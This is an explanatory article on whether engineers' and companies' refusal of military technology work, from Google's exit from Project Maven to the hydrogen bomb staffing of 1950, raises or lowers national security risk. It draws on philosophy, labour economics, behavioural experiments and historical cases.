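# Refusing Military Technology Work: Does It Lower or Raise National Security Risk?

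## What refusal means and what the dispute is about

Some engineers, scientists and companies decline to build technology for the military. Critics argue that this makes their country weaker and less safe. Defenders answer that the work goes ahead without the people who refuse, or that some weapons endanger the country that builds them. The dispute is older than the computer industry, but it returned to the news in June 2018, when Google announced it would leave Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage with artificial intelligence (AI).

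Gregory Allen, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the critics' case in the journal *Nature* that same month. In *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), he noted that roughly 4,000 of Google's 85,000 employees had signed a petition against building "warfare technology", and wrote that such recusals "create a great moral hazard". He argued that advanced AI will enter the armed forces as inevitably as electricity did, and that because the change carries ethical and technical risks, the military needs talented researchers, including Google's, to handle it well. The title refers to only *some* military work, which leaves room for refusing the rest.

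In economics, moral hazard is the temptation to take more risk when somebody else bears the loss, as when a fully insured driver parks carelessly. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary who commissioned Maven, used the phrase in roughly that sense a few days later. According to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018), he told a conference that employees who fear their software will kill people should consider that going without it puts others in danger, perhaps "500 American lives".

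### Kinds of refusal

In this dispute, refusal means declining, leaving or limiting work on military technology for reasons of conscience or judgement. A firm that turns down a contract because the profit is too small is not refusing. Military technology ranges from basic research that an army may one day use, through logistics software and tools with both civilian and military uses, to weapons that kill. Many people work somewhere in the middle of that range without having chosen to. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune (2026) that people who work on a general-purpose technology such as AI had not expected to end up at a defence contractor.

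Refusal can be individual, like Nolan's resignation, or collective, like the Google petition. People outside a company can also refuse together. Researchers signed an open letter against Google's military work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*. In April 2018 fifty academics pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was helping an arms company build autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons (Belfield 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*).

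Companies can also refuse, and for them the distinction between total and selective refusal matters most. Deborah Johnson, who writes on the ethics of engineering, separates a researcher's decision whether to do military research at all from the decision where to draw a line within it. The opposite of total refusal is what Johnson calls the "guns for hire" view, which holds that engineers should sell their skills to anyone who pays, presumably within the law. Selective refusal falls between these positions and means accepting some military work while turning down particular weapons, uses or customers.

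Many AI researchers seem to oppose some kinds of military work but not others. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a survey of machine-learning researchers, measured their attitudes on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The average was −1.3 for work on lethal autonomous weapons, −0.3 for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 0.5 for military logistics. The surveillance figure does not prove indifference, because support and opposition can offset each other in an average. Still, the gap between weapons and logistics is too wide for a community that rejects all military work.

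Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was the most prominent selective refuser of 2026, though it was willing to supply the military. It won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and the government accepted its limits on use. In January 2026, a Pentagon memorandum required all contracts to include an "any lawful use" term within 180 days (University of Oxford, 2026). This term lets the military use a supplier's AI for any legal purpose, with no limits from the supplier. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the Pentagon pressed four leading AI companies to agree and that Anthropic held out.

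Refusers also differ in whether they leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called the two responses to an organisation that goes wrong *exit* (quitting) and *voice* (arguing from inside). Nolan chose exit. Microsoft employees chose voice when they wrote to their chiefs that "we demand a say in how our work is used" (reprinted in War on the Rocks). OpenAI and Google employees did the same in early 2026, when they urged their leaders to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous killing without human oversight, according to Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026). Each response can strengthen the other. Belfield traces the influence of AI staff to their scarcity, since employers listen to people they would struggle to replace. Nolan thinks layoffs have since weakened that influence.

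The 2026 letter addressed the demands of the "Department of War", which is the Department of Defense. President Trump signed an order in September 2025 that made the older name a secondary title for official correspondence and public communications, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). The department now calls itself by that name, but only an act of Congress can change its legal name, according to USAFacts' *Department of Defense or Department of War*.

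### Whose security, and for how long

National security risk is the chance and severity, for a specified country, of war, defeat, coercion, weapons accidents and misuse of force. The political scientist David Baldwin, in *The concept of security* (1997), defines security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values", meaning things a country already has, such as its territory and independence. Baldwin prefers this to "absence of threats" because a state can make itself safer without removing a threat, just as building codes reduce earthquake damage without preventing earthquakes.

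The chance of war and its severity can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new weapon cuts the chance of war over twenty years from 10% to 5% but makes any war three times as deadly. If a war without the weapon would cause one unit of deaths, the expected toll rises by half, from 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 units to 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. Someone who looked only at the chance of war would miss this increase and call the weapon a success.

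Baldwin also asks for whom a policy provides security, and people on both sides of this dispute answer differently without always noticing. Work counted the lives of Americans and their allies. Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher who spoke later at the same event, objected that counting lives saved obscures a technology's later effects, and that multinational companies that aid the American defence industry might also aid other countries. Most recent disputes concern American companies, so the country in question is usually the United States, but a weapon that makes the United States safer can make its neighbours or rivals less safe.

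Whether refusal raises or lowers risk can also depend on the period considered. In Baldwin's example, a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect a householder from the neighbours this year, but befriending them may be better in the long run. Similarly, an engineer who refuses to write software that spots ambushes could raise risk next week, when a patrol would have used it, and lower risk thirty years from now, when it might have changed how armies fight.

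### Four terms, on one street

Four more ideas recur throughout the argument, and all of them can be explained with the example of a street of twenty houses whose residents pay for a night guard.

The *counterfactual effect* of a refusal is the difference between what happens if someone refuses and what would have happened if they had not. For example, the guard might quit on principle because the residents want the guard to carry a gun. If the agency sends an equally good guard the next evening, the resignation has almost no effect on burglary. If nobody else nearby will take the job, the effect is the loss of all the protection the guard gave. If the replacement is worse, perhaps because they drink, the effect is the difference in protection between the two guards.

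*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Suppose a burglar hopes to steal $2,000 and would pay $10,000 to avoid arrest. If the chance of arrest is one in ten, his expected loss is $1,000, so the burglary is worth trying. If the street hires an armed guard who raises the chance to three in ten, his expected loss is $3,000 and he stays at home. Strong locks also discourage him, by reducing what he can expect to steal. States likewise threaten to punish attackers and build defences that would make attacks fail. But the armed guard may also frighten residents of the next street into hiring their own, leaving both streets paying more without feeling any safer. Scholars of international relations call this the *security dilemma*.

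A *public good* is a benefit that reaches everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. A guard who patrols a street keeps burglars away from every house, including those of households that have never paid. National defence is the standard example, since an army that deters an invasion protects every resident.

Number 7 is a *free rider*, someone who benefits from a shared effort without bearing a fair share of the burden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the temptation to free ride arises when each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, when the burden of contributing is likely to outweigh what a member gets back from it, and when one member's choice hardly affects what the others do. The entry gives volunteering for military service against an outside threat as an example of a contribution. If every household reasons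 as number 7 does, there is no guard and so nothing to free ride on. But number 7 alone may do the street no harm. If the other nineteen houses cover the bill, the guard walks the same round, and the complaint against number 7 is about fairness.

### The case against refusal

The critics' argument has four premises:

1. When people or companies refuse, the military gets less technology, or gets it later, or gets worse technology.
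2. The people who do the work instead are less careful.
3. A weaker military means more national security risk.
4. The refuser takes unfair advantage of protection that others provide.

These claims are partly independent. The claim that the military gets less implies danger only if a weaker military means more risk. The claim about careless replacements doesn't depend on either premise, because accidents and misuse can increase even if the military gets everything it ordered. The charge of unfairness is not about risk, and it could be true of a refuser whose absence had no effect. The claims about military losses and replacements are also in tension, because the more readily others take over the work, the less the military loses.

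Several people have argued that refusal hurts the military. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, warned that "this country is going to be in trouble" if big technology companies turn their backs on the Pentagon, as War on the Rocks reported. To show what was at stake in Maven, Work said that three seven-person teams working constantly could look through only about 15% of the drone video. According to Axios' *What we're reading*, General James Holmes, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, feared that Google's very public withdrawal would keep other companies away, making the loss larger than one contract.

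Allen's argument depends more on care than on quantity. Josh Marcuse, then executive director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, made a similar appeal at the conference where Work spoke. He said that "AI done properly is really, really dangerous" and that the Pentagon wanted companies' help to be "safe practitioners". An engineer writing for IEEE EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, also came to think, after a change of mind, that it would be good if more conscientious graduates joined the defence industry. There they could question whether an operator at a comfortable console should kill people thousands of miles away, and place limits on the weapons they helped to design.

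Palantir, a software company that sells to the American military, has bluntly linked strength to safety. In its 22-point manifesto of April 2026, the company argued that the next era of deterrence will depend on AI and that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about building AI weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*). The Pentagon took a similar position on speed in a January 2026 memorandum, which instructed the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what people intend. People who refuse military work can dispute the Pentagon's judgement about which risk is larger.

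Palantir also makes the charge of unfairness. The manifesto draws on a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and Nicholas Zamiska, who argue that Silicon Valley owes the United States a "moral debt" because the software industry grew out of a partnership with the government. The University of Technology Sydney's review *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025) quotes their phrase "obligation to participate in the defence of the nation". Karp and Zamiska also want the United States to consider ending its all-volunteer force so that everyone shares the risk of war. Palantir took on Maven after Google left and profits when the government buys more software, so there is reason to check its claims about adversaries with some care, but its financial interest has no bearing on whether engineers owe a debt.

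### Two replies

One reply, the replacement argument, is that refusal changes nothing because someone else will do the work. Axios made a version of it in 2018, predicting that Silicon Valley would not shy away from military contracts and noting that Google had just pitched its AI to special operations forces. The argument is awkward for both sides, because if it is right, refusers have neither weakened their country nor restrained anything. Allen's comparison with electricity has a similar weakness. Armies were perhaps bound to adopt electricity, but it does not follow that any particular electrical weapon was inevitable or had to arrive in a particular year.

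The other reply is that refusal reduces risk. Joseph Shoer (2018), an aerospace engineer, argues that colleagues should refuse to work on nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons (missiles that manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound), antisatellite weapons and ballistic missile defences, because all of these make "our troops, our population, our nation, and our world less safe". Missile defences are meant to protect, but the usual worry is that they create a security dilemma, in which a rival who fears losing the ability to strike back builds more missiles to get through them.

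This position does not require pacifism. A person can believe that a weak army invites attack, help to build radios and armoured vehicles, and still refuse to build a missile shield. Such a person accepts the critics' general rule that weakness brings danger but denies that it applies to every weapon. The position does depend on many engineers refusing, though, and Shoer addresses front-line aerospace engineers as a group. If one engineer refuses alone and a colleague takes over the work the following week, the shield arrives on schedule and the refusal has made nobody safer.

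## Whether someone else does the work anyway

People also use the replacement argument to justify making or selling weapons. When members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia in October 2016, the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, replied that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries" (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*).

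Four decades earlier, the philosopher Jonathan Glover had examined the same reasoning. Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but adds, truthfully, that someone else will do it otherwise. The argument has four steps:

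1. If the scientist refuses, someone else will take the job.
2. That person will do the same work, equally well and equally soon.
3. So the country will have the same weapons whether or not the scientist refuses.
4. If refusing leaves the outcome unchanged, the outcome gives the scientist no reason to refuse.

The first three steps are claims about hiring and output, which can be true at some laboratories but not others. Only these three matter for national security risk. The fourth is a moral claim, and someone who thinks making nerve gas is wrong whatever the consequences can accept the other three and still turn the job down.

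Glover worried that the excuse "someone else will do it anyway" justifies too much. Someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or police torturer, and most people would not take the excuse seriously in those cases. Yet he thought anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to answer.

### Contributions too small to notice

An engineer on a project with thousands of staff may instead think that one person's part is too small to matter. Glover treated this as a separate argument and answered it by distinguishing two kinds of threshold. An election has an *absolute threshold*. A candidate whose rival has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and further votes change nothing. In an electricity shortage, by contrast, someone who leaves a heater on might lengthen everyone's power cut by a hundredth of a second. Nobody can notice that,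 but the harm is real and grows with every extra heater. Glover called the point at which people can notice the difference a *discrimination threshold*.

For harms that grow gradually, he proposed a *principle of divisibility*, which holds that if a hundred acts together make a noticeable difference, each act accounts for a hundredth of it. He defended it with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's meal. The following week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl of a hundred beans. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet the village goes as hungry as before. Anyone who counts unnoticeable harms as zero has to conclude that none of the bandits did any harm the second week.

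Both kinds of threshold occur in defence work. If 200 engineers together cut an interceptor's launch time by ten seconds, each has cut it by a twentieth of a second on average, and under the principle each gets that share of the credit or blame. A radar that has to work on the day of an attack is more like an election, because a month's delay makes no difference if the radar is still ready in time. Critics of refusal can also use the principle, since a thousand resignations, each too small to notice, may leave an air force short of radar engineers. But dividing the effect among engineers does not answer the claim that a refuser would be replaced, because the interceptor launches just as quickly if the next candidate would contribute the same twentieth of a second.

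Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't settle whether it matters that someone else would do the work anyway, because the result depends on how fully one describes the act, as Glover pointed out, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the world would be much worse. If every qualified scientist accepted such a job only when an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, the world would be no worse than it is. Ignoring what other people will do gives a different answer, but it can be dangerous. In Glover's example, a state in a balance of terror disarms because it would be good if every state did, and it may not survive if its rivals keep their weapons.

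Glover found side effects a more promising answer. Someone who refuses can look for more useful research, whereas the other applicants probably do not choose projects for their usefulness. A refusal on principle may make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and the refuser can campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. Sometimes one person's act leads others to do the same, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover called these processes *spirals*. General Holmes feared a spiral of this kind, in which Google's public exit from Maven would keep other companies away.

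Side effects do not always favour refusing. Glover imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no hope of other work, for whom they might favour taking the job. Where side effects do not answer the argument that someone else would do the work anyway, he thought people should accept that refusing makes no difference. He rejected an absolute ban, and the principle, taken from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world but not through me.

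### What the replacement would have done

As with the night guard, the effect of a refusal depends on how far the replacement differs from the refuser. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) applies this reasoning to careers. In its example, Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker and the next candidate would save nine, so by taking the job she saves one extra life a week, not ten. Similarly, suppose an engineer would find ten faults a year in a missile's guidance software and the replacement would find nine. If the engineer refuses, the programme will find one fewer fault a year.

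MacAskill used the argument that someone else would do the work anyway to defend taking "morally controversial" jobs, including jobs at arms companies. He argued that a graduate can often do more good by taking a lucrative job of this kind and giving away much of the salary than by taking a lower-paid, blameless one. One of his conditions was that the graduate do no more harm than whoever would otherwise hold the job. He cited Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

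Schindler's case is awkward for critics who want reluctant engineers to join the defence industry. An engineer who takes a weapons job and deliberately works slowly weakens the military more than one who refuses and is replaced by an eager rival. In Bernard Williams's story of George, for example, the person who would take the chemical weapons job in George's place would work with far more zeal. Glover considered a scientist who takes the job to slow it down, and he doubted that anyone could keep up such deceit at work without it spreading to the rest of their life.

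MacAskill wrote that controversial careers pay more because fewer people want them, and also that more people want them than there are places. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the higher pay attracts the extra applicants. In that case, employers are paying for replacements, and each further refusal should raise the price a little. He acknowledged in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated than in Sophie's case. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already described one complication, that the replacement usually leaves another job, which somebody else then fills, and so on.

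80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill and Todd founded, later backed away from the idea. Its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* advises readers to ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, and adds that people with a good personal fit for a job are probably not especially replaceable. 80,000 Hours also disputes the moral step of the argument, noting that on most theories that look beyond consequences, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so.

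### How much labour the military loses

Economists can estimate partial replacement with two numbers. When an engineer withdraws, employers are one person short and pay rises slightly. Higher pay closes the gap from both sides, because it attracts engineers from other work and also leads employers to drop some posts. The *elasticity of supply*, Es, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1%. The *elasticity of demand*, Ed, is the percentage by which the number of posts shrinks. The newcomers and the dropped posts must add up to the one missing person, and they stand in the ratio Es to Ed. So employment falls by this fraction of a person:

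Ed / (Es + Ed)

If the air force will fill a fixed number of posts whatever the wage, Ed is 0 and it loses nobody when one engineer refuses. If Ed and Es are both 1, it loses half a person. If Ed is 0.5 and Es is 1.5, it loses 0.5 / 2, or a quarter. The table also shows how much one refusal changes the total wage bill, assuming every engineer earns $150,000 and gets the same rise. The last two rows show what happens when engineers are slow to move.

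| Ed | Es | Labour lost | Rise in wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | $150,000 |
| 1 | 1 | half a person | none |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | a quarter of a person | $37,500 |
| 1 | 0.2 | five-sixths of a person | none |
| 0 | 0.2 | none | $750,000 |

The last figure comes to $75 per worker in a workforce of 10,000, though it looks absurdly large for a single resignation. An employer that could offer extra pay only to the new recruit would spend far less.

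In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee noted that most research spending is salaries and that the number of researchers responds little to pay, so a significant fraction of any increase in government spending goes into higher wages. He found this effect in American wage data, particularly for scientists in fields related to defence, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of how effective research funding is may be 30 to 50% too high. As an illustration, if a 1% rise in pay increased the number of researchers by 0.2% (a figure that is not Goolsbee's estimate), a 10% larger budget would raise wages by about 8% and the number of researchers by less than 2%.

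Goolsbee's finding suggests that Es is low, at least in the short run, but the loss also depends on how the government funds the work. If a laboratory has a fixed sum of money, a 1% rise in pay forces it to cut about 1% of its staff, so Ed is 1 and the laboratory loses most of one person's work when someone refuses. If a programme has a fixed design and its managers can ask for more money, Ed is close to 0 and a refusal raises spending instead. Many programmes probably fall between the two. An inelastic supply of scientists therefore weakens the replacement argument, because the military either loses work or spends more.

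However, Goolsbee's result concerns the supply of scientists as a whole, and defence employers can also hire them away from civilian firms. The supply of engineers *to defence* is therefore more elastic than the total supply of engineers, so the military's loss may be closer to a quarter of a person than to five-sixths. Software engineers are probably easier to replace in this way than nuclear physicists, because they can move between an advertising company and a weapons contractor with little retraining. If qualified applicants are already queuing at the present salary, the next one takes the post and neither pay nor staffing changes. MacAskill had this situation in mind when he called such careers competitive.

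If the total number of engineers is fixed, anyone who replaces a refuser has to come from another engineering job. Suppose a refuser moves from a missile contractor to a civilian firm, and defence loses a quarter of an engineer after replacement. Civilian employers gain one engineer and lose three-quarters of another, a net gain of a quarter. If the refuser instead leaves engineering to teach music, civilian employers lose the three-quarters and gain no one. Goolsbee similarly argued that government funding crowds out private invention by raising the wages that even unsubsidised firms must pay.

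The civilian work that suffers probably uses the same skills. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column, reports Goolsbee's finding that defence money substantially raised the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get the same rises. So a replacement at a missile contractor is more likely to have left an aircraft or electronics firm than a mine or a road-building company. If that firm then hires from another, as in Todd's chain, the loss passes from firm to firm until an employer drops a project rather than match the new wage.

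### How people behave when others will do it

Economists have also tested what people do when they think their own refusal will not matter. In the main experiment by Falk and colleagues, 124 people, mostly students, each chose between taking €10 and saving a mouse. The experimenters gassed the mouse if the participant took the money, and 46.0% took it. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, each group with eight mice. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died, so refusing saved them only if the other seven also refused. In these groups, 58.6% took the money, including at least one person in every group, so all of the groups' mice died.

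A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. When participants decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight. In another version, group members chose in turn and knew what earlier members had done. Overall, 72.1% of them kept the money, as did about 95% of those who knew that somebody had already destroyed the donation. Their situation most resembles that of an engineer who knows that a rival has accepted the job.

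In the mouse groups, 17.9% of participants who were certain that their refusal would save nothing still refused. In the charity groups, the people who chose first overrated their influence. On average, they put the chance that everyone else would donate at 31.3%, but the donation survived for only two of the 17 first movers who gave up the money.

A better-known experiment is weaker evidence about replacement. In 2013 Falk and Szech compared people deciding alone whether to let a mouse be killed for money with a market in which a buyer and a seller bargained over €20 and a deal killed the mouse. In the market, 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less, against 46.0% of people deciding alone, and Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode morals. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reproduced the gap with a different harm. Participants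 could take money at the cost of a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery, and 41.2% were willing to do so alone, against 74.5% in the market.

But in both studies people deciding alone chose once, while the traders played ten rounds, and this repetition explained the gap. When Bartling and colleagues let both groups choose once, the shares were 41.2% and 41.8%. When both played ten rounds, they were 69.4% and 74.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Each seller also faced a single buyer and had no competitors, so nobody in that market could say that a rival would make the deal instead.

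*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) studied the excuse that someone else will do it anyway, using situations in which a competitor might step in if a participant gave up a profitable deal. According to the 2017 version, people did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly where there was no such norm. The 2023 version more cautiously describes the results as consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. If this carries over to weapons, engineers should be less ready to use the excuse for poison gas, which most people condemn, than for drone software, on which their colleagues disagree.

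These studies show how people behave when they believe others will act in their place. They can't show whether an air force would find another radar engineer, because the experimenters set the rules that made refusing ineffective. Falk and colleagues estimated that, with enough experience, almost everyone in the mouse groups who weighs consequences would take the money, because each person who takes it makes it less likely that anyone else's refusal would matter. Engineers who expect others to accept military work may reason the same way and accept it themselves, which would make replacement more likely. By contrast, Holzmann (2026) found that total harm rose when another consumer could step in for someone who refrained from a polluting purchase, apparently because others did step in and not because people expected them to.

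### Two claims that conflict

If someone else does the work an engineer refuses, the military does not lose the technology. A critic therefore cannot claim that the same refusal is both pointless and dangerous to the country.

Defenders of refusal face the same difficulty. An engineer who says that refusing does no harm because someone else will do the work cannot also claim to have held back a dangerous weapon. Project Maven does not settle which claim is true. The work continued under Palantir after Google left, but that does not show how long the change took, what it cost or how good the result was.

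One of several intermediate positions is that refusal delays the work. Suppose it holds up a coastal defence system by three months, and the chance of an attack in any year is 2%. The chance of an attack during the delay is about 0.5%, and if one comes, the country lacks whatever protection the system would have given. If the system would instead have alarmed a neighbour into arming, the delay gives the country three months of lower danger. Critics and defenders of refusal can agree on the length of the delay and disagree about whether it makes the country safer.

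Even if someone else does the work, refusal may make it more expensive. A programme that spends an extra $37,500 on wages still gets its weapon, but the money may come from a different weapon, a hospital or taxpayers. The work may also be worse, as when the replacement finds nine faults in the guidance software where the person who refused would have found ten. A critic can accept that replacements do everything the military orders and still object that they are less careful, and that refusal therefore raises the risk of accidents without weakening the armed forces.

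The same critic can also think that a junior programmer's resignation is futile and a chief designer's is dangerous, or that a loss is serious for six months and negligible after five years. The elasticity formula does not help with the chief designer, because it treats engineers as interchangeable. If only five people understand how a particular warhead ages and one leaves, higher pay will attract more applicants but not a replacement with the same knowledge.

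## How much a weapons programme depends on particular people

It is hard to tell how much any one refusal has set back a weapons programme, because few hard-to-replace scientists have refused and because wars, new machines and new ideas changed the pace of weapons work at the same time. Much of the evidence comes instead from cases in which a government dismissed scientists or a foreign state killed them. These losses are larger and more sudden than a few resignations.

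### The Nazi dismissals

In April 1933, the Nazis ordered the removal of "non-Aryan" civil servants, including university professors. More than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. During the war, bombs destroyed university buildings. Neither loss depended on how promising a department's research was, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare the effects of losing people with those of losing buildings and equipment.

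Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that losing 10% of scientific talent cut research output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of physical capital cut it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle would fall to about the 42nd percentile after losing the scientists, but only to the 48th after losing the physical capital. The damage from losing people also lasted, unlike the damage from bombing.

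Waldinger found in earlier research that departments that lost professors declined because their later hires were weaker, not because the remaining colleagues became less productive. A weapons laboratory might suffer in the same way if a famous designer resigned in protest and talented graduates then applied elsewhere, in which case most of the harm would come years after the resignation. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of a refusal. Germany and Austria removed 93 of their 535 university chemists, more than one in six, and the law that removed the Jewish ones also barred other Jews from replacing them, whereas a laboratory that loses one physicist to conscience can still hire from everyone else.

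The dismissals also show what a country gains when leading scientists arrive. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) studies 26 dismissed chemists who moved to the United States. It compares American patents in the 60 classes of invention where these émigrés held patents with those in 106 classes where only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

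The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow. To allow for this, the three economists predicted the émigrés' fields from the fields dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, when nobody could have chosen a subject with an American career in mind. This raised the estimate to 71%. The estimates shrank most when the economists allowed for growth already under way in each class, so part of the increase might have happened without the émigrés.

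Most of the extra inventing came from newcomers to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Established inventors did not become more productive. This suggests that critics of refusal may underestimate the loss when they count only the refuser's own work, since a leading scientist also attracts people who would otherwise have done something else. But extra talent does not always increase total output. Moser and colleagues cite research by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived in their fields, possibly because the two groups competed for journal space and other limited resources. In a laboratory with a fixed number of senior posts, one person's refusal may likewise open a post for someone else.

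Chemical patents are also only an indirect measure of weapons work. Moser and colleagues could not measure what the émigré physicists contributed, because their work was often secret and they rarely patented it. Yet the physicists probably had the greatest effect on security. The émigrés Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe were central to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Germany therefore lost skills that its enemy gained, whereas a refuser who moves to civilian work at home takes skills away from the military without giving them to a rival.

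### Leaving the atomic bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its project, and he left, sailing for Britain on Christmas Eve. He spent the rest of his career there, applying nuclear physics to medicine. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. The project tested its first bomb less than seven months after he left.

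Rotblat's departure probably made no difference to that date. He was one scientist in a huge project that was close to finishing, and he could not start a wider exodus because the laboratory's intelligence chief made him keep his reason secret. The official reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His essay *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) describes why nobody followed him. According to Rotblat, the most common reason among colleagues with a social conscience was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it.

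### Staffing the hydrogen bomb

Refusal was far more common five years later, when the United States set out to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. In 1949 its advocates expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed an all-out effort to build one. President Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, needed theoretical physicists.

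Many of the physicists Los Alamos wanted for the hydrogen bomb would not come. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts that Bethe, who had led the laboratory's Theoretical Division during the war, told its director, Norris Bradbury, that the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". In March, Bradbury reported that Julian Schwinger would not come "as things stand now" and that Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'". He thought the lack of enthusiasm among Oppenheimer, Bethe and other senior physicists was influencing younger ones. Kirtley Mather, a Harvard geologist, spoke of scientists who had taken an informal vow against research meant for destruction, and the Atomic Energy Commission was finding it "extremely difficult" to mobilise the people it needed (Mather, 1950, *Prof. Kirtley F. Mather, February 19, 1950*). Universities were also reluctant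 to release their best physicists.

Several of the holdouts soon changed their minds. John Wheeler, who was on sabbatical in Europe, went to Los Alamos after Niels Bohr asked him whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb. Bethe had told Bradbury that he might reconsider if war broke out, and he and others reluctantly agreed to consult after the Korean War began in June 1950. In this case, fewer scientists refused as the danger grew, which limits the harm that refusal could do in an emergency. Refusal could still do harm, because work on a weapon that takes years to design has to start before the emergency.

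Wheeler still found too few theorists, so he set up a second group at Princeton, where more were willing to work. In March 1951 he wrote to Feynman that the shortage of people to assess ideas and make early designs was "terrifying", and that Feynman would make more difference there than anywhere else. Feynman declined.

The laboratory grew despite the refusals. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, Bethe (1989) reports that its Theoretical Division had more than thirty scientists during the war, eight in 1946 and more than fifty in 1954. The division grew from 22 to 35 during 1950, when the refusals were most visible.

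Officials and scientists argued bitterly over whether the refusals delayed the bomb. Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission who later became its chairman, blamed the project's slowness partly on its unpopularity with physicists and partly on its small staff. Bethe replied that a hydrogen bomb required an idea that would work, a capable team, highly efficient atomic bombs and fast computers, and that most of these were missing in 1949. The design Teller was promoting rested on calculations from 1946. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam checked them on his own initiative and found that they were wrong and the bomb would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen. More recruits would have been working on a design with little chance of success.

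In early 1951, Ulam and Teller found a workable idea for the hydrogen bomb, which was to use energy from an atomic bomb to compress the hydrogen fuel instead of merely heating it. They reported the first part of the idea on 9 March, twenty days before Wheeler wrote his letter to Feynman. The United States tested the design on 1 November 1952, less than 20 months later. Bethe argued that more effort on the old design would never have led to the new one.

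He had a motive for playing down the shortage because he had contributed to it. His argument also leaves open whether a larger group of theorists would have found the new idea sooner. Ulam found his part of it while studying ordinary atomic bombs, so it might have occurred to someone who was not working on the hydrogen bomb. The delay caused by refusals depends much more on who refuses than on how many do. Suppose that 35 theorists each have an independent 2% chance per year of finding the idea. Their combined rate is about 35 × 0.02 = 0.7 a year, so the average wait is 1/0.7 years, or about 17 months. If five of them refuse, the average wait becomes 20 months. If one of the 35 is instead a genius with a rate of 0.3 a year, the average wait for the full group is about 12 months, and that one person's refusal adds more than five months.

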